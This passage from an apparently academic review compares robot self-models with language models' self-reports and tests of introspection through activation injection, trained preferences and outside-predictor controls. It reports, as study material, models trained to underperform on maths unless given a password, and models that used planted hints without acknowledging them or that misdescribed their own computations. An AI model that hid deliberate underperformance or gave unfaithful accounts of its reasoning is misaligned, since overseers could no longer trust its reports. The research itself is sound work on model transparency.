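Researchers have already combined reading a network's internal activity with changing it in other systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a probe to read the plans of an agent that plays a box-pushing game, then added the internal pattern for "the agent will never step here" at chosen squares and compared the plans with and without it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes could read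 task information from a language model, but replacing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's next action in any of 456 runs. The information may have been spread over several layers, so a failed intervention does not show that the model does not use it.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes trials in which the researchers erased a walking policy's memory before every command. Erasing the memory can show whether it matters, but not whether it contains the length of a leg. A full test would read a limb's property from a walking policy's memory and then alter it there, but this may not have been done yet.

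Li and colleagues came closest to the full test by running one frozen policy with different descriptions of the same body. The robot failed under severe changes when the policy was given the description of a standard Go2 but kept walking when it was given the estimated description, so the description must have made the difference. But the engineers built the policy to take a body description as input, so the experiment does not show whether a policy like LocoFormer forms one on its own. Even if the full test succeeded on such a policy, the altered state might only select a gait that suits short legs. Researchers could distinguish this from a model of the leg by checking whether the same change also affects a different task, for example by changing how far the robot reaches when it presses a button with that foot.

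## What could take the body's place for a network without one

The experiment proposed for walking policies looks inside a network for the length of a leg, but a language model has no legs. It runs on physical computers, but Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls the dialogue agents built on language models disembodied because they do not act in continuous time, through a body in one place, on a lasting spatial world that they share with others. Any self-model in such a network would have to be about something other than a body, and researchers would need something other than a ruler and a camera to check it.

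### Four conditions that the best robot cases meet

A self-model is easiest to check when it meets four conditions, and the starfish robot's model met them all. First, people can measure what the model describes without using the model, as they could measure the robot's leg with a ruler. Second, the system learns the model from its own evidence, which for the starfish was its tilt readings. Third, the model reflects changes the system wasn't told about, such as which leg has become shorter. Fourth, the system acts on the model, so errors have consequences, and a bad enough error would have left the robot stuck.

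Many useful models fail at least one of these conditions. An engineer's description file guides a robot's movements, and anyone can check it with a tape measure, but it is not based on the robot's own evidence and does not change when a link bends. The model for damaged vehicles received a description of the damage in words, so it relied on someone to report the change.

The argument for applying the same check to a network without a body runs as follows:

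1. People can check a robot's self-model because they can measure and alter the body it describes.
2. People can also measure and alter a network's weights, its behaviour, and its activations, which are the numbers its units compute while it runs.
3. Therefore, people can check a network's self-model in the same way.

The second premise is true for anyone who has the network's files, but someone who can only chat with the network can measure little beyond its behaviour. The weak point in the first premise is the word "because", since checking a robot's model also requires a prediction that can be tested by measurement. If the model puts the tip at x = 26.0 cm, someone can check that with a ruler. A sentence like "I weighed both options" can't be tested until somebody specifies which measurement would count against it. The conclusion also assumes that the network has a self-model to check.

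### A network that switches off its own parts

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, comes close to such a check. He built small artificial networks of 24 components and had a program switch components off to learn what they did. He knew each component's role from the design, but hid it from the program by shuffling the names. Three components were critical. In three redundant pairs, either member could do the job alone, and in three synergistic pairs, the members contributed only while both worked. The other components had standby duplicates, served as duplicates, or did little or nothing.

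The program measured the damage C as the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the normal variance of that output. For two components i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

Suppose switching off either member of a redundant pair alone causes damage of 0.01, and switching off both causes 0.30. J is then 0.28. In a synergistic pair, switching off one member removes the pair's whole contribution, so the damage might be 0.30 whether one or both are off, and J is then −0.30.

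The program switched off each component alone and some components in pairs, fitted a self-model to the results, and predicted the damage for the pairs it had not tried. Tomaszewski tested those pairs only after freezing the model. As the number of training pairs rose from 4 to 56 of the 276 possible, the average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In another experiment, he assigned the results to the wrong pairs before fitting, and the error was 0.074 instead of 0.014. The model's accuracy therefore depended on what it had learned about particular components.

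It found the critical components without error, but so did much simpler methods. It got the sign of J right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of the synergistic ones. Tomaszewski could identify this systematic error because he had designed the network.

These experiments satisfy three of the conditions. The design supplies an independent reference, the evidence comes from tests on the network itself, and the program later used the model to choose between actions. But the program always had the names of the components it was switching off, so the tests do not show whether it would detect a change made by someone else. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and nobody has a list of what a language model's components really do.

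### Whether a computation can be the target

One objection is that a robot's network models an arm, which is separate from the computation that does the modelling. A language model that modelled its own processing would have to store that model in some of the same weights that do the processing. Even Tomaszewski's experiments do not have this overlap, because the predictor is not one of the 24 components.

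A self-model can be partial. The signed-distance network for the four-joint arm leaves out the arm's motors, wiring and weight, but it is still good enough to plan with. A language model could similarly contain a small model of a few of its own tendencies. It would not need to model the part that does the modelling, just as the arm's network does not need to model itself.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's definition of a self-model is broad enough to apply to a network without a body. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), he describes it as a representation that is active from time to time and whose content depends on the system's own properties. He does not restrict these properties to the body, though many of his examples are bodily. In one, a mirror changed a man's self-model without changing his body. The man had a phantom left arm that had felt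 frozen for years. When he put his right hand in front of the mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been, he felt the missing arm move. When he closed his eyes, it felt frozen again.

Metzinger also uses the starfish robot as an example. He contrasts it with the phantom-limb patients because it restructured its model after losing part of a leg. He concludes from the robot that a self-model does not require life, consciousness or language, and that it helps with planning and fast learning. In his view, the model also lets the robot control its body as a whole and, in that functional sense, own it. He considers this the decisive first step towards becoming an autonomous agent.

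Lipson describes self-modelling as a primitive form of self-awareness. Metzinger is more cautious and treats awareness as a further step. One requirement he sets for even minimal consciousness, in *Precis of Being No One*, is transparency, which means that the system cannot recognise its model as a model.

If self-models do not require language, a network's sentences about itself are different from its self-model. Tomaszewski's program has a self-model but produces no sentences, and a language model might produce fluent sentences about itself without having a self-model. Metzinger's account also does not fully answer the objection. The robot's self-model is useful because it lets the robot control its whole body, and it is unclear what a chat model would control as a whole.

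### Units and levels of description

Two people who measure the same robot link and get different lengths can find out why, because length has an agreed unit. There is no agreed unit for describing how a network made a decision. Suppose a network rejects a loan application. One engineer might explain that the applicant's debts were too high, another that a particular group of neurons was strongly active, and a third that the training data contained few approvals for similar applicants. All three explanations can be true, so it is hard to say whether a self-report that matches one of them is right or wrong.

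Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the description in advance and turning it into a prediction, such as "With debts £5,000 lower, the network would have approved the loan." Rerunning the network once with the lower debts shows whether the prediction is correct. Robotics needs such conventions too, for instance about where on the wrist an arm ends.

Causal abstraction is also a more general method for testing a description at a chosen level, though the researcher still has to supply the description. As Tomaszewski describes it, the researcher proposes a simpler causal model of what the network does, then intervenes on the network's corresponding internal states to check whether the network responds as the model predicts.

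Two link lengths determine the position of an arm's tip in every pose, whereas a network's self-model could be right about the effect of debts and wrong about the effect of income. Whether a component matters to the output can also depend on which other components are working. In a redundant pair, one member does not matter while its partner works, but it does once the partner is off. A self-report about whether that member matters cannot be checked unless it states whether the partner is working.

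### Learned text and evidence about oneself

A language model learns from human writing, some of it about language models. It can output "I am a neural network trained on text" because of what it learned from that writing, just as it can output the capital of France. The sentence is true, but it isn't based on evidence the network gathered about itself. Self-descriptions can also follow cues that anyone can read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model's report of its temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are, followed the style of its text instead of the real setting. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

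The robot case suggests a test. Researchers can alter a network after training, leave the alteration out of everything it reads, and check whether its self-description changes accordingly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes this part of the definition of an introspective report. The report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that changing the described state would change the report. That influence must also stay internal, so a report does not count if the network infers that something is wrong from odd words in its earlier output.

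*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a faithful report, which matches the system's behaviour, and a grounded one, which gives the behaviour's true cause. Training a network to give correct reports may not make those reports grounded. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning led to a "causal bypass", in which the report does not depend on the internal signal in the intended way. It also found that intervening on the network during training could fix this.

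Some of these requirements are stricter than any the robots had to meet. Chen and colleagues' arm learned its shape from five depth cameras, and a laptop with the same recordings and joint readings could have learned the same model. The arm had no privileged access, meaning internal information that an outside observer lacks. This didn't make its model any less accurate, so a network's self-model could pass the tests used on the robots and still not count as introspection.

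Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this definition by reading its own transcripts and drawing conclusions that any other reader could draw. The looser definition is enough for checking whether a self-model is right, but a stricter one that excludes such conclusions matters if people want to learn something from the network that they could not learn from its transcripts.

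### Making errors cost something

A robot arm with a wrong model of itself misses the cup, but a language model can give a false account of how it added two numbers and still get the sum right, and the conversation continues. If training rewards accounts of how a model works at all, it may reward the ones people find plausible.

Designers can make a network's success depend on its self-model. For example, they could have a language model predict its own accuracy on a question, then use that prediction to choose between answering directly and using a calculator. Overconfidence would produce wrong answers, and underconfidence would waste time on unnecessary calculator use.

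Tomaszewski tested whether a self-model helps a program choose less damaging changes to the network. The program picked one of several changes, and he scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the least damaging change available and 1 for the most damaging. The average regret was 0.383 when the program chose at random and 0.261 when it used the self-model. The same fitted model was present in both conditions, so the improvement came from using its predictions.

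However, a simpler program that added up the results for single components had an average regret of 0.286, and the difference from 0.261 could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the self-model helped, but not that the program needed one.

### Questions that disturb the answer

Computing a self-report changes a language model's activations, whereas measuring a robot's link with a ruler does not change the link's length. The state that the model describes may no longer exist by the time the report is complete.

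A robot's arm keeps its shape while the robot learns to model it, but a network can change permanently as it learns to model itself. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), networks learned to predict their own internal states alongside a classification task. They became simpler as a result, which made them easier to predict, and the effect grew when the training gave more weight to self-prediction.

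A question changes the network's state temporarily, so an experimenter can save the state beforehand, run one copy with the question and another without it, and compare the report with the undisturbed copy. Training changes the network permanently. The experimenter can still check the self-model against the trained network, but even an accurate self-model may provide little information about how the original network worked.

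An experimenter can also copy a network exactly, which is impossible with a body, and start any number of runs from identical copies with the same random numbers, without wearing anything out. The experimenter can remove a component, put it back exactly, and confirm that the network behaves as before, whereas a robot's link may sit slightly differently after being unscrewed and refitted. Activations can be read to the last digit, without the noise of a camera or a marker. But exact values are useful only to someone who knows what they represent, and nobody knows that for most of a language model's activations.

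### A simplified model that works

A self-model may not have to be very detailed if its main purpose is to guide action. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has built a theory of awareness on this idea. In his account, attention is a process in which signals in the brain compete and some become stronger than others. The brain also has a simplified model of this process, called the attention schema, and uses it to control attention much as it uses a model of the arm to control the arm.

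In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) says the attention schema leaves out neurons and inhibition, and depicts attention as something like a mind vividly taking hold of an object. He thinks this is why people say they have conscious experience, which is a much more disputed claim than that a simplified model is useful. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* likewise says the schema lacks detail because control does not require a complete representation. The schema might also help people predict their own behaviour. *The attention schema theory* gives the example of a dieter who understands attention well enough not to stand next to the dessert tray all evening.

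*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes an experiment by Wilterson and Graziano in which an artificial agent had to track a ball in a noisy environment and catch it with a paddle. The agent needed an attention schema to learn to control its attention. It remained unclear whether the designers had to build the schema in or the agent could have learned one, and which features of the task made it necessary. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a self-model is useful than that a system can learn one from its own data.

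Graziano also explains how to work out what a simplified model represents. In his example, a man called Bob closes his eyes and reports that his arm is raised, and a scientist checks. Bob cannot describe the bones and blood vessels in his arm. A laboratory trick can make him report the wrong position, and if he lost the arm, he might still feel it. Graziano still concludes that Bob has a model of his arm, because the arm roughly matches his description and nearly always moves when the description changes. The thing modelled must also be able to affect the brain physically, or the brain could not build a model of it. The pattern of blood flow in Bob's brain is inside his head, but he cannot report it because, as far as anyone knows, his brain has no model of it.

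Bob's statement depends on information that passes from his arm to his body model, then to his thinking, and then to speech. An error can enter at any step, so a false statement does not prove that the body model is wrong. Likewise, if a language model's self-reports draw on a self-model, a false report does not prove that the self-model is wrong.

Bob's model can leave out the bones and still be right about his elbow. But a model can also be useful when it is wrong about what it predicts. Suppose a language model gets 90% of short sums and 40% of long ones right, while its self-model predicts 95% and 10%. If it uses a calculator whenever the predicted accuracy is below 50%, it makes the same choices as it would with the true figures, despite the error of 30 percentage points for long sums. If the calculator then becomes so slow that it is worth using only below 30%, the language model will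 keep using it for long sums when it should not. Similarly, both of Chen and Tan's models completed the easy pick-and-place task, although they differed in accuracy.

Predictions can also be accurate without being very useful. When Tomaszewski averaged over all the untested pairs, adding the results for single components gave an error of 0.004, against 0.027 for the learned self-model, because most pairs hardly interact. In the later experiment on choices, the same kind of addition had an average regret of 0.329 where redundant pairs mattered, compared with 0.012 for the learned model. On ordinary choices addition did better, with 0.006 against 0.211. A low average error can therefore hide mistakes in the cases a decision depends on, so it makes sense to measure a self-model's errors directly and also to test it on a range of decisions.

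### Four candidates for the target

What a network's self-model could be about has at least four answers, each with a rough counterpart in the two-link arm.

| Target | Counterpart in the arm | Example of a prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future behaviour | Where the tip will arrive | The network will choose answer B | Run the network |
| Present activations | Current joint angles | The network is now representing the sea | Read or alter the internal state |
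| Trained-in dispositions | Link lengths | The network usually accepts risky bets | Run many trials, or retrain the network and repeat them |
| Mechanism | How the joints and links connect | The network adds the tens and the units separately | Switch off or replace parts |

Future behaviour is the easiest to check, because the prediction and the result can both be plain answers. The prediction and the result should come from separate copies of the network, because a single copy might choose B just because its own prediction of B is in the text before it. A correct prediction is weak evidence about the inside of the network, just as predicting the tip perfectly when the arm was straight was weak evidence for the arm model's lengths of 33 and 17 cm. An outsider with enough examples of the network's behaviour might predict the same answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence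 mixed on whether models have an advantage over such outsiders.

A network's activations are the counterpart of a robot's joint readings, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) borrows the bodily term for access to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states, as distinct from knowledge of general facts about oneself. Activations are difficult to check against because they must first be interpreted. To check whether a network is representing the sea, researchers need a reason to believe that a certain pattern of activity represents the sea, and that reason can be mistaken.

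A network's dispositions are probably the nearest substitute for a body. They persist from one conversation to the next, but further training can change them without the network being told, much as the Cornell team shortened its robot's leg. They are harder to measure than the length of a link. If a network accepts 70 of 100 risky bets, its true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%, and that rate may change with the wording of the bets. "Usually" would be correct anywhere in that range, so a useful self-model should give a number and specify which kinds of bet it covers.

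People who ask a language model why it gave an answer usually want to know the mechanism, which is the hardest of the four to check. Tomaszewski could compare his program's findings with the design of the circuit. A trained language model has no such design, so an experimenter has to work out what would follow if the self-report were true, and test that. If the network adds the tens and the units separately, as it reported, removing some part of it should make the tens wrong but leave the units correct. Failing to find that part would not refute the report, because a redundant part could take over when the first is removed. The experimenter would have to switch off both to see the effect.

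## Testing what language models say about themselves by altering them

Researchers can change a language model's weights or activations and then ask it about the change, much as they can shorten a robot's leg and check whether its self-model reflects the new length. The closest counterpart to a known limb length is a preference that the researchers choose and train into the model without ever stating it. They then ask the model to describe that preference.

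### Preferences with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character took whichever option had the higher score:

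score = Σ weight × value of the attribute

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 100 for quiet and −50 for floor area, with values running from 0 to 1. This example leaves out his other three weights. A flat with 0.9 for quiet and 0.8 for floor area scores 50, and one with 0.6 for quiet and 0.1 for floor area scores 55, so he takes the smaller, noisier flat. The training data contained 50 such choices for each character but none of the weights.

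To measure what the models had learned, the team gave them new choices and calculated the weights that best explained their answers. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, with no earlier choices to look back on, the models stated how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. When the models without fine-tuning answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat cannot explain the result.

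The reports are informative but rough, since a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale, so an arm model with every length 10% too long would still correlate perfectly with the real arm.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest value found in people, about 0.80. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But a model could do fairly well on these ordinary preferences by stating what most people would want, because they were not random.

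Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also does not rule out the possibility that fine-tuning produced two separate habits, one of choosing by the weights and one of stating them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau looked for a connection between the two, using open models whose internals they could examine. They first repeated the training on the Qwen3 family, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to choose by the intended weights, with a correlation of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

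In a further run, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights while its reports still correlated at 0.25 with its choices. Later in the same training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. Learning to make the intended choices therefore does not automatically make a model's reports accurate.

Where the preference sits in the network seems to matter. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its weights did much better when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the preference has to be in early enough layers for the parts that produce descriptions to use it.

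They also trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small add-ons, for the largest model. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each adapter, the team estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. These two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the adapters that gave accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. The team then switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the other task. The adapters that gave accurate reports needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports draw on some of the same stored information. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot establish whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy.

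Language models that haven't been trained to have particular preferences give less reliable reports about their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between two profiles and named the attribute that mattered most. A statistical model fitted to their earlier choices predicted new ones well, but the attribute the language models named only partly matched the one that best explained their choice.

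### Trained-in habits

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk, but did not describe it. The models could then report the tendency with some accuracy, without the examples in the prompt. Such a report gives the direction of a change but not its size, like knowing that a leg has become shorter but not by how much.

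Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have access to their own tendency to take risks, or that training on risky choices may also have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by changing the behaviour in another way, for instance by altering the models' activations, and checking whether the description changes too.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train models to give such reports. The researchers give many copies of a model one known habit each, such as answering maths questions correctly only after a password. They then train a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own habit, and test it on copies not used in training. The soft actuators described earlier were similarly trained on many kinds of injury before the test. In both cases, people supply the correct answers during training, so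 the system does not discover by itself how to interpret its state.

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. After training, every model predicted its own acquiescence much better, but the training had also changed how acquiescent it was. Researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training, or a model can score well by describing how it used to behave.

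### Concepts added to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's activations temporarily instead. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern at one layer while the model answered a prompt, which explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before using the word itself, and named the right concept.

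At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. To check whether the injections simply made the model say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, and it did not say yes more often. When he left out the prompt's explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

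*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on open models. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections, detected and correctly named 4.6%, and raised no false alarms. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

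The researchers also suppressed the internal pattern that leads the finished model to refuse requests. Detection rose to 63.8% and correct naming to 24.1%, with 7.3% false alarms. Post-training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, which would hide some of what it can detect.

Prompts can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. By default, the model denied that anything had happened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to the injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the team had injected, out of the roughly 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification.

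Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms. In Gemma, certain features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default, and an injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of later ones, so the model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports the same split in behaviour. A Qwen model gave no false positives in 30 control trials and a Llama model gave none in 50, but both often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

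It is also doubtful that the models detect changes to their activations specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added a manipulated prompt as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both results are consistent with the models reacting to anything unusual. A walking robot has a similar problem when a slippery floor produces the same residual as a short leg.

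Singh and colleagues also require that, for introspection in a strong sense, the report come from a representation of the internal state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be reliable without one. The six-legged robot's damage alarm was a rule of this kind. It went off when the robot's body rocked by more than 5°, and it was useful, but it was not a model of the robot's legs.

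Asking the model where the alteration occurred avoids a bias towards answering yes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered its activations during one of them by adding a pattern four times as large as a typical activation. Guessing would identify the right sentence 11.1% of the time. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the alteration was at the first of its 64 layers, but only 37.7% when it was at the seventh.

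The team also trained a simple classifier on the activations at the point where the model answers, and the classifier identified the right sentence 99.1% of the time. It was right 37.2% of the time even when the network had its random starting weights, so the alteration leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any learned ability to inspect it. Early in training, the classifier scored 98.3% while the model's answers were at chance. The task may require only reading a conspicuous signal, though Rubin and colleagues have not shown that the model uses the trace their classifier found.

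In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread", which did not fit the conversation, in Opus 4.1's previous answer, and the model said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before that answer, the model said the word was intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier activations, and altering them made the report false, much as a slipped joint encoder gives a robot the wrong position for its arm.

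### Accounts of how an answer came about

Knowing that a pattern is present does not explain how the model uses it. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a well-known example, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, and the model could have learned the description from text, but it does not match the traced computation. The tracing is itself a simplified reconstruction, so it is a less certain reference than measuring a robot's body with a ruler.

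Researchers can also test a model's explanation by altering the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice example came first. The models started to favour the first answer but generally gave other reasons. When researchers planted hints in prompts, models used them but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

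Training can improve such explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer to predict how changes to a fixed target model's activations or prompt would affect its output. The explainer could be a copy of the target or a different model. They obtained the correct answers by making the changes and recording the results. In one task, they ran the target on a sentence about Paris, replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome, and checked whether the output changed. In another, they removed part of a prompt, such as a hint.

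In a third task, the explainer received an internal feature of the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and described the kind of text that activates it, such as names of cities. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions, as judged by a language model. The second measures how well the descriptions predicted the strength of whole activation patterns, which were not part of the training.

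| Explainer | Match with reference | Prediction of activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, better of two versions | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They report the same pattern in the other two tasks. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative with different weights, did just as well as the target on both measures. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, so being the same network may not be necessary. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in format. The larger Llama scored only 12.6 on activation patterns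 until the team trained the step that converts the target's activations into the larger model's format. The researchers also supplied the feature as an input, so the explainer did not have to find it inside itself.

Even when a language model reports an internal value accurately, it can be basing the report on something else. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Zilu Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active one of its neurons was while it read a text. The reports matched the neuron's values well when the researchers left the neuron alone. When they overwrote its value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to use other signals that usually accompany the neuron's activity. Similarly, a robot that reported its commanded joint angles instead of the measured ones would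 seem accurate until someone disconnected a motor and the two sets of angles differed.

The team removed most of this error by also overwriting values during training and treating the new value as the correct answer. The improved reports worked at new positions in a text, but not for neurons or layers absent from the training. Reports of values that had not been overwritten also became more accurate in unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, so this training improved more than the score on an artificial test.

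### Whether an outside model predicts as well

A model that describes itself accurately may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack. The most important control is to give another model the same evidence and see whether it describes the first model just as accurately. If it does, the self-description can still be true and useful, but it is not evidence of privileged access.

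The comparison has to test each model on both its own answers and the other's. Suppose model A predicts its own answers correctly 80% of the time, and model B, trained on the same records of A's answers, predicts them correctly 70% of the time. A may have access to something that B lacks, or A may be better at predicting in general. If A also predicts B's answers better than B does, general skill is the more likely explanation.

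Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the usual form of this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on the same data. The first models predicted these properties better than the others did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to information about themselves. But a model could have such access by silently computing its answer and then reporting the requested property. Doing so is more like moving an arm and measuring where it ends up than predicting its position from a model of the arm. It uses information inside the network but does not require knowledge of how the network works.

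Later results are mostly less favourable. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences directly measure what it has learned about language. If a model had privileged access to what it has learned, its answers to questions about grammar should match its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's probabilities would predict. The researchers found no evidence of this.

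The temperature test described earlier, in which an outside model did just as well, comes from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Song, Mahowald and two others. They asked models to write factual or "crazy" sentences about subjects such as elephants and unicorns.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and on similar claims about the other model. Training substantially improved their predictions, but each model was no better at predicting its own behaviour than the other model was.

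Sometimes the outsider doesn't have to be a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models had to classify their own internal conflict between a stored fact and a false claim in the prompt. In one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of Llama's computation, was right 50% of the time.

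In the experiment with attribute weights, an outsider with the training examples could estimate the intended weights from the choices. The intended weights correlated at 0.84 with the weights GPT-4o actually used, so the outsider's estimates could come close to that figure. The model's own reports correlated at 0.54 before it was trained to report its weights and at 0.74 afterward. The model can state something it learned without being told, but its reports are not the best way to find out what it learned.

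Privileged access remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The advantage that Binder and colleagues found has not appeared in several later tests, and the advantage in feature descriptions disappears when the outside model is closely related to the one it describes. In the injection experiments, the text stays the same, so the model must be using information from inside the network, but that information may show little more than that something has been disturbed.

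### Comparison with the starfish robot

The table compares the language-model experiments on the four conditions that the starfish robot's model met.

| Experiment | Independent measurement | Own evidence | Change not told | Acts on the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute weights | Yes, from choices | Unclear | Yes | Not shown |
| Trained-in habits | Yes, from behaviour | Unclear | Yes | Not shown |
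| Injected concepts | Yes for the injection, less surely for its meaning | Partly | Mostly, though the prompt mentions the possibility | Not shown |
| Account of addition | Partly, from the trace | No sign of it | Not tested | Not shown |
| Explanations trained on interventions | Yes | No, researchers supply the answers | Not tested | Not shown |
| Neuron values, trained with overwriting | Yes, exactly | Partly, after training with supplied answers | Yes | Not shown |
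| Predicting own behaviour | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not shown |

Of the conditions, these experiments most often meet independent measurement, because researchers either chose the alteration or could record the behaviour. The models' own evidence is harder to judge. The starfish robot tried movements and recorded what happened, whereas the language models mostly learned from examples that people had selected. An injected pattern affects the model's report from inside the network, but the model does not explore its activations to learn what such a pattern means.

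None of the experiments demonstrates that a model acts on its self-report, so this condition is the one met least often. The shared parts that Atkinson and colleagues found suggest that a model's choices and reports have a common cause, but the choices do not depend on the reports, so a model that states the wrong weight for quiet can still choose the right flat.

The closest case of a language model correcting its behaviour comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They altered models' activations to push answers off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the alteration was still active. Suitable prompts and training on examples of self-correction made the recovery stronger.

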